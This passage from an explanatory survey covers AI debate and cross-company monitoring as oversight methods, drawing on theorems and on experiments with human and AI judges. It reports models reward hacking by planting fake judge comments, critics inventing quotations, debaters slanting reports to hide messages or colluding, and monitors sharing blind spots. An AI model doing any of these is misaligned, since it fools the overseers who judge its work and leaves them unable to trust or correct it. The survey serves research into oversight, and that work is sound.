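Here *q* is the question, the *x*'s are the statements in order, and *H* is the judge's verdict, where 1 means the defender wins. The formula means that the defender can choose an opening statement, and then an answer to each reply the opponent might make, so that the judge rules for the defender.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that each really tries to beat the other. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes on the final point. Irving and colleagues therefore call the theorem an analogy, and they do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

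Debate may fail when judges already believe something false. A single debate follows only one line of argument, which may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. It might help to have several judges vote, to train them, or to find out which questions they judge badly. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), which introduced the idea to a wider audience, adds that nothing guarantees that training will teach debaters to play perfectly. Debaters also use more computing power than systems that simply answer, so developers might choose less safe methods that need less of it.

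### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Assuming perfect play hides a serious problem. A debater may know that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. After testing debates between people, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

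They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. A computer can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors. For example, if *n* is an odd prime, dividing 2^(*n*−1) by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. For *n* = 15 the remainder is 4, so 15 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. More powerful tests of this kind work on very large numbers, so both debaters can know that RSA-2048 has prime factors without knowing what they are.

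Now suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. A number that is not prime always has a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the possible factors up to that point into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but the honest critic has to guess which, because finding the factor may take longer than the age of the universe. The debater then splits the chosen range again, and the critic must guess again. If the critic guesses wrong even once, it ends up attacking a true statement and loses.

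The judge might try to prevent this by ruling that a critic wins if it can show that there is a flaw somewhere, even if it cannot say where. But a dishonest critic could then defeat a long, true argument by making the same claim, whereas requiring critics to find the flaw lets obfuscated arguments win. Obfuscated and honest arguments look nearly the same to the judge because, in both cases, one debater says that the long argument is probably sound, the other says that it probably isn't, and almost every step that anyone checks is correct.

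Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring example itself would defeat debate. The honest side could explain that errors are much easier to find in the proof of a primality test than in a list of ranges without factors, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence that it is correct. But Barnes and Christiano built obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and found no general way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones. A debater can even construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where the flaw is, by resting the false answer on many relevant-sounding claims that each have about an even chance of being true.

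They concluded that we can only trust an argument if random checking would find its flaws, so it must either be short or be robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. The economic models also stop applying to obfuscated arguments. Opposed interests bring out evidence that someone holds or can feasibly find, but in an obfuscated argument neither side can find the decisive fact.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one way around the problem. The debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge, and the judge checks only a small part of it. The side with the correct answer should then do better, even with limited computing time. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own calculation is short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' code example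 suggests that, for the grid software, the company's AI system would have to explain in advance how and why every piece of code works.

### Making the defender find the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the short debate but change who must find the error. They published their method, prover-estimator debate, in 2025 and corrected a mistake in its main theorem in July 2026. The prover still breaks its claim into subclaims, but the estimator, which acts as the critic, no longer has to pick out the false one. It only estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination. The prover then chooses a subclaim, labels the estimator's probability for it too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down. This continues until they reach a subclaim simple enough for a human to judge.

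At each stage, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities are inconsistent with its previous one in the direction the prover named, and a larger inconsistency brings a larger gain. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. At the last stage, the human's judgment replaces the new probabilities.

Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The estimator knows that one range does contain a factor, but not which one. It can give each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true while insisting that they cannot all be true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably choose a range without one, where the estimator's 90% is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the estimator can give each new subclaim 99%,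 which is only one point too low, so the prover gains almost nothing. The prover therefore loses when neither side can find the flaw, whereas in the original game the critic lost.

Suppose an honest prover has a true argument with 100 steps, all of which must be correct. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one step is false without saying which. It then gives each step a 99% chance of being true, only one percentage point from the truth, and gives the conclusion a 0% chance. The prover cannot point to a large error in the estimate for any step.

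Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most *ε*, the conclusion's is at most *ρε*. A low *ρ* means that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The argument with 100 essential steps has *ρ* = 100, since a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion.

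One example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 40 of 60 studies do. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If ten errors fell at random among the 40 studies, each study would have a 25% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion would certainly fail. This is the worst case, so *ρ* = 4.

An honest prover can win against any estimator if it has a stable argument made of subclaims that it can answer. Whether or not the argument is stable, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computing power than the prover has. In practice, however, each stage can have only a few subclaims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels of subclaims,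 it is only 1/256, where the largest single reward is 1.

A prover with an unstable argument loses even if its claim is true. The method would therefore turn some misses into false alarms, because it would reject a sound repair if the only argument for it was a long chain of steps that all had to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a system proposing software should instead provide enough tests that together support the code, even if no single test is conclusive.

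How much this matters depends on how many important decisions have stable arguments. Barnes and Christiano believed that many do not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should distrust any argument that depends on the exact results of many uncertain human judgments. That is reasonable for medical evidence, where other studies can offset one study's errors. It is less helpful in computer security, where one unguarded function can make an otherwise sound system unsafe.

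### A simpler game for the same arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, describes a simpler game. The defender breaks its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The critic then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and wins at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

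One example is a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the defender says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really support it, so the defender must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who doesn't know where the lies are can check one of the 66 at random and have about a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. With ten independent tries, the critic would find one about 95% of the time.

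If the defender says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single lie may be enough to create that majority. The critic would have only a one-in-50 chance of finding it. Under the new rules, the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive to a single lie, and the defender loses.

For other kinds of argument, the critic can calculate how often to pick each subclaim so that the chance of finding a lie is at least 1/*ρ*. When subclaims rest on further subclaims, the chances at each level multiply. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, the critic finds a lie at least once in 64 tries on average, so a few hundred debates would very probably expose a dishonest defender. By comparison, if every claim rests on 99 subclaims, checking the entire argument would mean judging 99³, or about 970,000, subclaims.

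The new protocol works for exactly the same arguments as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantees are stronger. They hold for each question, while prover-estimator debate allows the estimator to fail on some questions as long as it wins on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy in the new protocol, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy depends on how the prover plays, which makes the debaters harder to train.

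Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats the human judge as a black box that answers questions. Any such protocol needs on the order of *ρ*^*d* queries to find a false subclaim, where *d* is the number of levels. This result makes Barnes and Christiano's earlier conclusion about random checking precise. To judge more fragile arguments efficiently, researchers will have to assume something about how human judgments relate to each other.

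### Steering the judge with a correct answer

These guarantees cover only the verdict. A debater may be able to prove that a change to the grid software is unsafe by citing any one of several real defects. If it chooses the one that makes a particular supplier look careless, the verdict is still right, but the engineer may treat that supplier differently in later decisions.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this freedom mathematically. It uses a version of doubly-efficient debate in which one debater reports a probability for each step of a calculation, and the other can challenge a report that is too far from the truth. Because small errors do not affect who wins, the first debater can shade all its reports slightly upward to convey one hidden message or slightly downward to convey another. Each report reveals very little, but the total information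 can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the same way, a few tosses cannot show that a coin lands heads 51% of the time, but many thousands can.

The calculation measures how much information the transcript contains, whether or not the judge notices it. It shows that a debater can send a hidden message without losing, but not that the message would change anyone's mind. Real debates probably leave more room for influence than these numerical reports do, since debaters can also choose their examples and wording.

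Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy, in which the cross-examining debater also looks for small deviations that persist over several rounds. This makes a steady slant harder to hide, but it requires more work from the judge and does not rule out other hidden messages. Irving and colleagues had already suggested that judges penalise misleading behaviour when the other debater exposes it. Both remedies need an opponent that tries to expose the slant, so they would fail if the debaters shared a hidden aim.

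### Certifying answers and learning to give them

The theorems on debate also leave largely open how AI systems would learn to debate well. They show that a correct answer has a winning defence, but a system in training still has to find both the answer and the defence. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory has largely ignored this problem. They also think an AI system's advantage over humans will probably come less from computing power than from facts it has learned about the world, which makes learning central.

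In their model, the debaters face a series of questions without knowing in advance which arguments the judge will accept. After each debate they see the judge's verdict but not the true answer. For some problems, opposed debaters cannot learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters can after a fixed number of mistakes. This is probably because a critic who only wants to win has no incentive to choose the arguments that would teach the pair most about the judge. Cooperating debaters can choose those arguments, but they lose the rivalry that was supposed to keep them honest.

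This matters less to a regulator who asks two capable debaters about a single change to the grid, because they already know how to argue and the regulator only needs the debate to certify the answer. It matters much more to a company that trains its next system through debate. Li and colleagues' result helps somewhat, because a game in which honesty is always the best strategy should be easier to train on, but it also assumes that the judge's answers are correct.

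Lechner and colleagues find that a judge's mistakes can be especially damaging in training. In ordinary online learning, a learner that sees the true answers except for a few corrupted ones can reduce its error rate to roughly the rate of corruption. In debate, on some problems, a learner that would make only *d* mistakes with a perfect judge makes on the order of *d* × *k* if the judge gets *k* debates wrong. A judge who is right 99% of the time could therefore train a system that is wrong far more than 1% of the time.

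## What have experiments with AI debate found?

The theorems on debate assume ideal debaters and judges. Experiments test how much debate helps when it uses existing AI models and ordinary human judges. Researchers usually choose questions whose answers they already know, so they can count the judge's mistakes. They compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one side.

### Early experiments with hidden and visible evidence

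The first tests used human debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Judges had 90 seconds to look at each story. Quotations the writers chose made the judges more accurate, but the arguments did not.

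Neither argument responded to the other, which might explain the failure. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and gave judges five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

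Debate did much better when the judge could not see the story being debated. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave a story to two copies of an AI model and had them argue over three rounds for different answers to a question about it. Software showed the judge which quotations came from the story. In the consultancy comparison, a single AI consultant argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

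| Help given to the judge | AI judge's accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This supports the hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the judge could see some of the evidence only through the debaters, and nobody could forge the quotations, much as in Milgrom and Roberts's model.

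Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge is a weaker model than the debaters but sees the same material. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer. But on the tasks without hidden material, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

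For the power grid, these results suggest that debate would help a regulator who cannot see the company's test data. They leave it unclear whether it would help one who has all the code but struggles to follow it.

### A critic for a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges that can see everything but are less capable than the debaters. One AI system, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic built on the same model agrees or disagrees with the solution and gives reasons, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy comparison, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 logic puzzles, in which the task is to work out the rule that turns one grid into another.

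Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two scores, one for recognising right solutions and one for recognising wrong ones. Each score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

For right solutions, *P* is the share of the judge's approved solutions that were right, and *R* is the share of right solutions that the judge approved. The score for wrong solutions is calculated the same way, using the solutions the judge rejected. If 60% of solutions are right and the judge approves everything, its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.375 because it scores zero on wrong solutions.

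Debate improved macro-F1 in three of the five pairs of models:

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
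| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many right ones as before. A veto usually causes more right solutions to be rejected, but the critics avoided this, probably because the judge could ignore a bad objection.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. In the two critic–judge pairs that did not benefit from debate, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking for 67–82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but for only 16–31% in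 debate. Because both conditions failed in both pairs, the experiment cannot show which matters more. A regulator could test for both in advance by giving the critic and the judge old software changes with known faults.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals in the three pairs that benefited, judges reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. These tasks may not have needed the long exchanges that the theory of debate relies on, since a single failing test case can show that a program is wrong.

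### How much the judge relied on the critic

In a later account of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems. With the gpt-oss models, the judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The proposer's defence of its own work had lowered the judge's score, and adding a critic only offset that loss. A gain over consultancy can therefore exaggerate how useful debate is. On code and puzzles, however, the three pairs that benefited also did much better with debate than with the solution alone.

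The later account also shows that judges did worse when the critic was wrong. In the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is probably because critics are more likely to be wrong on harder questions. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges often simply accepted the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check it.

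If the judge copies the critic, there is in effect only one overseer. Elasky and colleagues always used a judge and critic from the same model family, which may have made their errors more alike than those of unrelated models.

### Human judges and AI judges

A judge may also start with a false belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct it. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

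Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, it did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate is encouraging, but participants could have scored 50% by guessing, and the debate group had more room to improve because it started ten points below the consultancy group. The experiment's 507 judgments were spread over five arrangements, so each had only about a hundred. In one arrangement, participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

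Judges were right more often when they were more confident. Judges who had read a debate on the exact question they were judging gave the right answer 61.3% of the time. Among answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75%, but only 28% of answers met it. A regulator could use debate to settle the cases where the judge ends up confident, and send the others for further testing.

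The results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though not quite significantly. Three small open models all did worse after the debate. Gemma-3-4B fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false view of each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4's. Some judges may have just been following the instruction to hold a view, so this is weaker evidence about whether debate changes real beliefs.

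Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. Their AI judges probably knew many of the facts already from training, so they had little to learn from the debate and could be misled by a good argument for the false statement. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did not already know the stories and benefited much more from debate.

### Several judges for one debate

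Combining several people's verdicts improved accuracy further. Carro and colleagues grouped the human judges' answers and took a majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting the votes by the judges' confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the highest final accuracy of any arrangement of human judges. The researchers calculated these votes from existing answers, so an experiment designed to test voting would provide stronger evidence.

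Discussion among the judges did not improve their accuracy. Judges who read a debate and then discussed it in small groups were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

Neither voting nor larger groups significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges. The accuracy of a weighted vote among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 52.5% to 55.3% after the debate, and seven copies did not benefit more from debate than three. When three copies were forced to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority gave in 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority.

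The correct view had no advantage either. In groups of three copies of one model that did not have to agree, 25.8% of judges who started in the minority with the right answer gave it up, while 17.7% of those who started in the minority with a wrong answer switched to the right one. But in groups of seven drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues also gave the members of these mixed groups different personalities, so the mix of models may not be the only cause of the improvement.

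If several engineers at the regulator judge a debate about the grid software, these results favour recording each engineer's verdict and confidence before they discuss it. A vote can then use what each of them noticed separately. If they discuss it first, an engineer who alone spotted the hidden path may give in to the others before voting.

### Training a system through debate

Irving and colleagues had proposed using debate to train AI systems, but the experiments described so far used it only to judge finished answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges were more accurate after debaters had trained to win. But the researchers assigned the answers the debaters defended, so the study did not show whether this training improves the answers a system chooses for itself.

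In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In the one-sided baseline, the judge read each solution eight times, and the model that proposed it (the proposer) was rewarded with the share of readings that approved it. In debate, the judge also read a critique. If six of the eight readings favoured the proposer, it earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. A third version, used as an approximate ceiling on performance, rewarded the proposer for matching the true answer.

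At its best, the baseline solved 72.6% of new problems, debate 74.7%, and training on the true answers 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the true answers, though this is a gain of only two percentage points. More importantly, the baseline's accuracy declined after its peak even though its rewards kept rising, while accuracy under debate stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training, and could easily release a system that had become worse.

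The baseline declined because the proposer learned to fool the judge, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. The proposer inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, used authoritative language, and sometimes claimed that a problem was flawed. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained fake comments. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not develop most of these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The judge's verdicts also stayed correlated with the true answers for much longer.

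### Critics that fool the judge

Critics learned to fool the judge too. In preliminary experiments with no length limit, critiques became longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards longer text. The proposer then had little to gain from being right. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a fixed limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The limit kept the game balanced, but it may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

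Even short critiques were not always honest. Critics pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When allowed 150 words, they used bold type and emphatic language. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, critics regularly invented quotations from the proposer's solution. With this weaker judge, letting the proposer reply made the judge more reliable and the proposer more accurate. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful when the judge is too weak to check a critique alone.

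Another of their experiments shows that knowing the truth is not enough to convince a judge of it. They trained critics separately, using the true answers. The critics learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for reaching the correct verdict themselves, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of it. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for them to learn what would persuade it.

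Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems. Debate training made the proposer more accurate in that experiment too. But critics increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections as training went on, which shows that a proposer can improve while the judge's verdicts on its work get worse.

That may be acceptable in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say developers would keep only the proposer's first answer when they use the system. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie if this makes the proposer more careful. On the grid, though, the critic's objections would determine whether a real repair is made before the heatwave, so an auditor who wins by inventing faults would cause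 false alarms and perhaps a blackout.

### Does the critic have to be a rival?

In the experiments by Elasky, Carro and Kenton and their colleagues, the same model played both sides. Carro and colleagues assigned the two copies opposite statements, while Kenton and colleagues gave the two roles opposite rewards. Two copies of a model may overlook the same flaw even when one has a reason to find it, so we can learn little from these results about overseers with separate origins, such as monitors from different companies.

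Opposite rewards changed how critics behaved. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to act as honest brokers and confirm correct solutions, and told others to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both kinds attacked the solution and quibbled over details. Some proposers were told to give wrong answers, but training overrode that instruction too, since solving the problem was an easier way to win. This fits Madison's view that officials need a personal motive to check each other, because instructions alone had little effect here. However, the training rewarded winning, which doesn't always require being right.

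It is less certain that the benefit comes from the critic's rivalry with the proposer. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree with the solution, which made them more like second reviewers than opponents, and they still helped in three of five pairs. Something about having a critic did matter, because a second consultant did not provide the same benefit on the programming problems. It added more arguments for a solution but did not independently check the first consultant.

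Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested how much it helps to make the critic try harder to win. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then simulated training by favouring the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, favouring the solutions the judge rated highest made the answers less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Favouring the most damaging critiques brought no further measurable gain.

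In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, by contrast, debate did no better than the one-sided baseline when the critic was a ready-made model that did not train alongside the proposer. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main experiment, so it could have missed a small effect. It also chose from a fixed set of solutions, whereas a proposer in training can keep looking for new ways around a critic that never changes. A critic may therefore need to keep adapting if the proposer does.

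Almost all of these tasks had answers that researchers could check. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning when there is no objective answer. Part of the decision about the grid software resembles the tested tasks, since a simulation can show whether a change keeps the power on. But whether the change gives the system too much authority is partly a judgment that neither a failing test case nor an answer key would settle.

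All the debaters also had a reason to oppose each other, or at least no reason to cooperate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned systems could easily collude to fool the judge. They recommend starting debate training while the systems are still aligned enough not to collude, and using full debates to look for bad behaviour only later.

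## Should the monitor come from a different company than the model?

Most of the debate experiments used copies of one AI model, and these copies may share blind spots. Using models from different suppliers is an obvious remedy. On the grid, one company would supply the AI system that proposes changes, and a competitor would supply the monitor that reads them.

Supporters of using another company's model as the monitor think that it will make different mistakes from the model it oversees, and that a competitor won't want to hide the first company's faults. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, two rival companies might train their models on much the same text, so that both models miss the same kind of flaw.

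### Different companies, same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time if they chose at random. They picked the same one 60% of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

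Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But an overseer most needs to catch the plausible mistakes, because a monitor that makes the same mistake as the AI system will approve the change.

Models from the same company picked the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, whoever made them. On HELM, sharing a company raised agreement by about two percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. On the other leaderboard, sharing a company added about seven points and higher accuracy added about five. Some pairs agreed unexpectedly often, including a model from Google and one from the company Writer that have no publicly stated connection but picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got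 wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. They had to allow for the fact that two accurate models agree often just by being right. The basic form of their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so we expect them to match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A similarity of 0 would mean they match no more often than models with unrelated errors, and 1 would mean they always match. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave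 each option.

This trend is worrying if we hope that better models will check each other better. But more capable models also make fewer mistakes, so two of them can be more alike and still miss fewer problems together. To see whether a monitor from another company helps, we need to measure how many joint misses it prevents.

### Pairing models from different families

Gorbett and colleagues measured this for 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. A family is a line of models that one developer builds in much the same way, such as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models judged claims from five datasets, which included simple facts, common misconceptions and questions about a passage of text. Two models had a joint miss when both accepted the same false claim.

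For the main comparison, the researchers used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's judgment from the numbers inside its network rather than from its written answers. One kind, the mass-mean probe, averages the internal states for true claims and for false claims, then checks which average a new claim's state is closer to. The other, a logistic probe, uses statistics to fit a dividing line between true and false claims.

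Pairing models from different families instead of the same one made their errors less correlated, but did not consistently reduce how often both missed the same false claim. With mass-mean probes, the error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint misses fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and joint misses rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

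The rise came from an imbalance in the sample. Two of the five families had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could only appear in mixed pairs, so leaving them out gives a fairer comparison. The table uses the earlier formula to divide joint misses into those expected if the errors were unrelated and those that correlation adds.

| Probe | Pairing | Expected if errors were unrelated | Added by correlation | Joint misses |
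|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

About half of the joint misses would have happened even if the two models' errors were unrelated, because both models are often wrong. Using models from different families can reduce only the other half, by about one percentage point at most. This gain appeared with only one kind of probe, and it was no longer statistically significant when Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar size.

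Using a more accurate method to read the same two models prevented about four times as many joint misses as the best result from changing the family. When the researchers used the models' written answers, adjusted so that they accepted claims equally often, joint misses were 13.3%. Switching to mass-mean probes cut this to 9.1%. The errors did not become any less correlated, so almost all of the improvement came from each model being right more often. The comparison was not perfectly fair, because the researchers trained the probes on labelled claims but did no such training for the written answers.

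Joint misses ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models. A regulator would probably gain far more by measuring the errors of several candidate pairs and choosing the best than by only requiring that the two models come from different companies.

All of these experiments concern unintentional mistakes on fixed questions. If the grid's AI system adds a hidden path on purpose, the flaw doesn't come from a misconception that the monitor might share. The system might still get past a monitor from its own family more easily, since it could use what would convince itself to guess what would convince the monitor. A monitor from another family might be less predictable, which is a reasonable argument for a different supplier, but measurements of error correlation neither support nor refute that argument.

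### Nine judges with the information of two

If one monitor from another company adds little, a panel from many companies might do better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

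Kohli calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had about 2.2 effective votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). As the panel grows, this number approaches 1 / 0.391, so even a thousand such judges would provide less information than 2.6 independent ones. The first five judges supplied 90% of what all nine did.

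A majority vote among the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli's model of independent judges with the same strengths and weaknesses predicted about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8% on this test, and it clearly beat the panel on three others, by 84.2% to 77.7% on one. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the model's prediction.

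Model family made little difference here too. Pairs of judges from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini highest at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel had just 1.9 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. By contrast, Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. Human labels also defined the correct answers, which may bias the comparison in the humans' favor, but the result suggests that a human auditor could add more than another AI model.

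Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found a similar limit among small models. They tested how well 16 judges could tell whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct. The best judge, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best jury of three, drawn from the top five judges, did three times the work to reach 89.61%. Letting judges discuss their verdicts made them less accurate. The best discussion among judges of different designs scored 3.3 points below its strongest member, a larger loss than in the best discussions among copies of one model. Discussion had helped the mixed groups that Carro and colleagues tested, but these results show that mixing models does not reliably make discussion useful.

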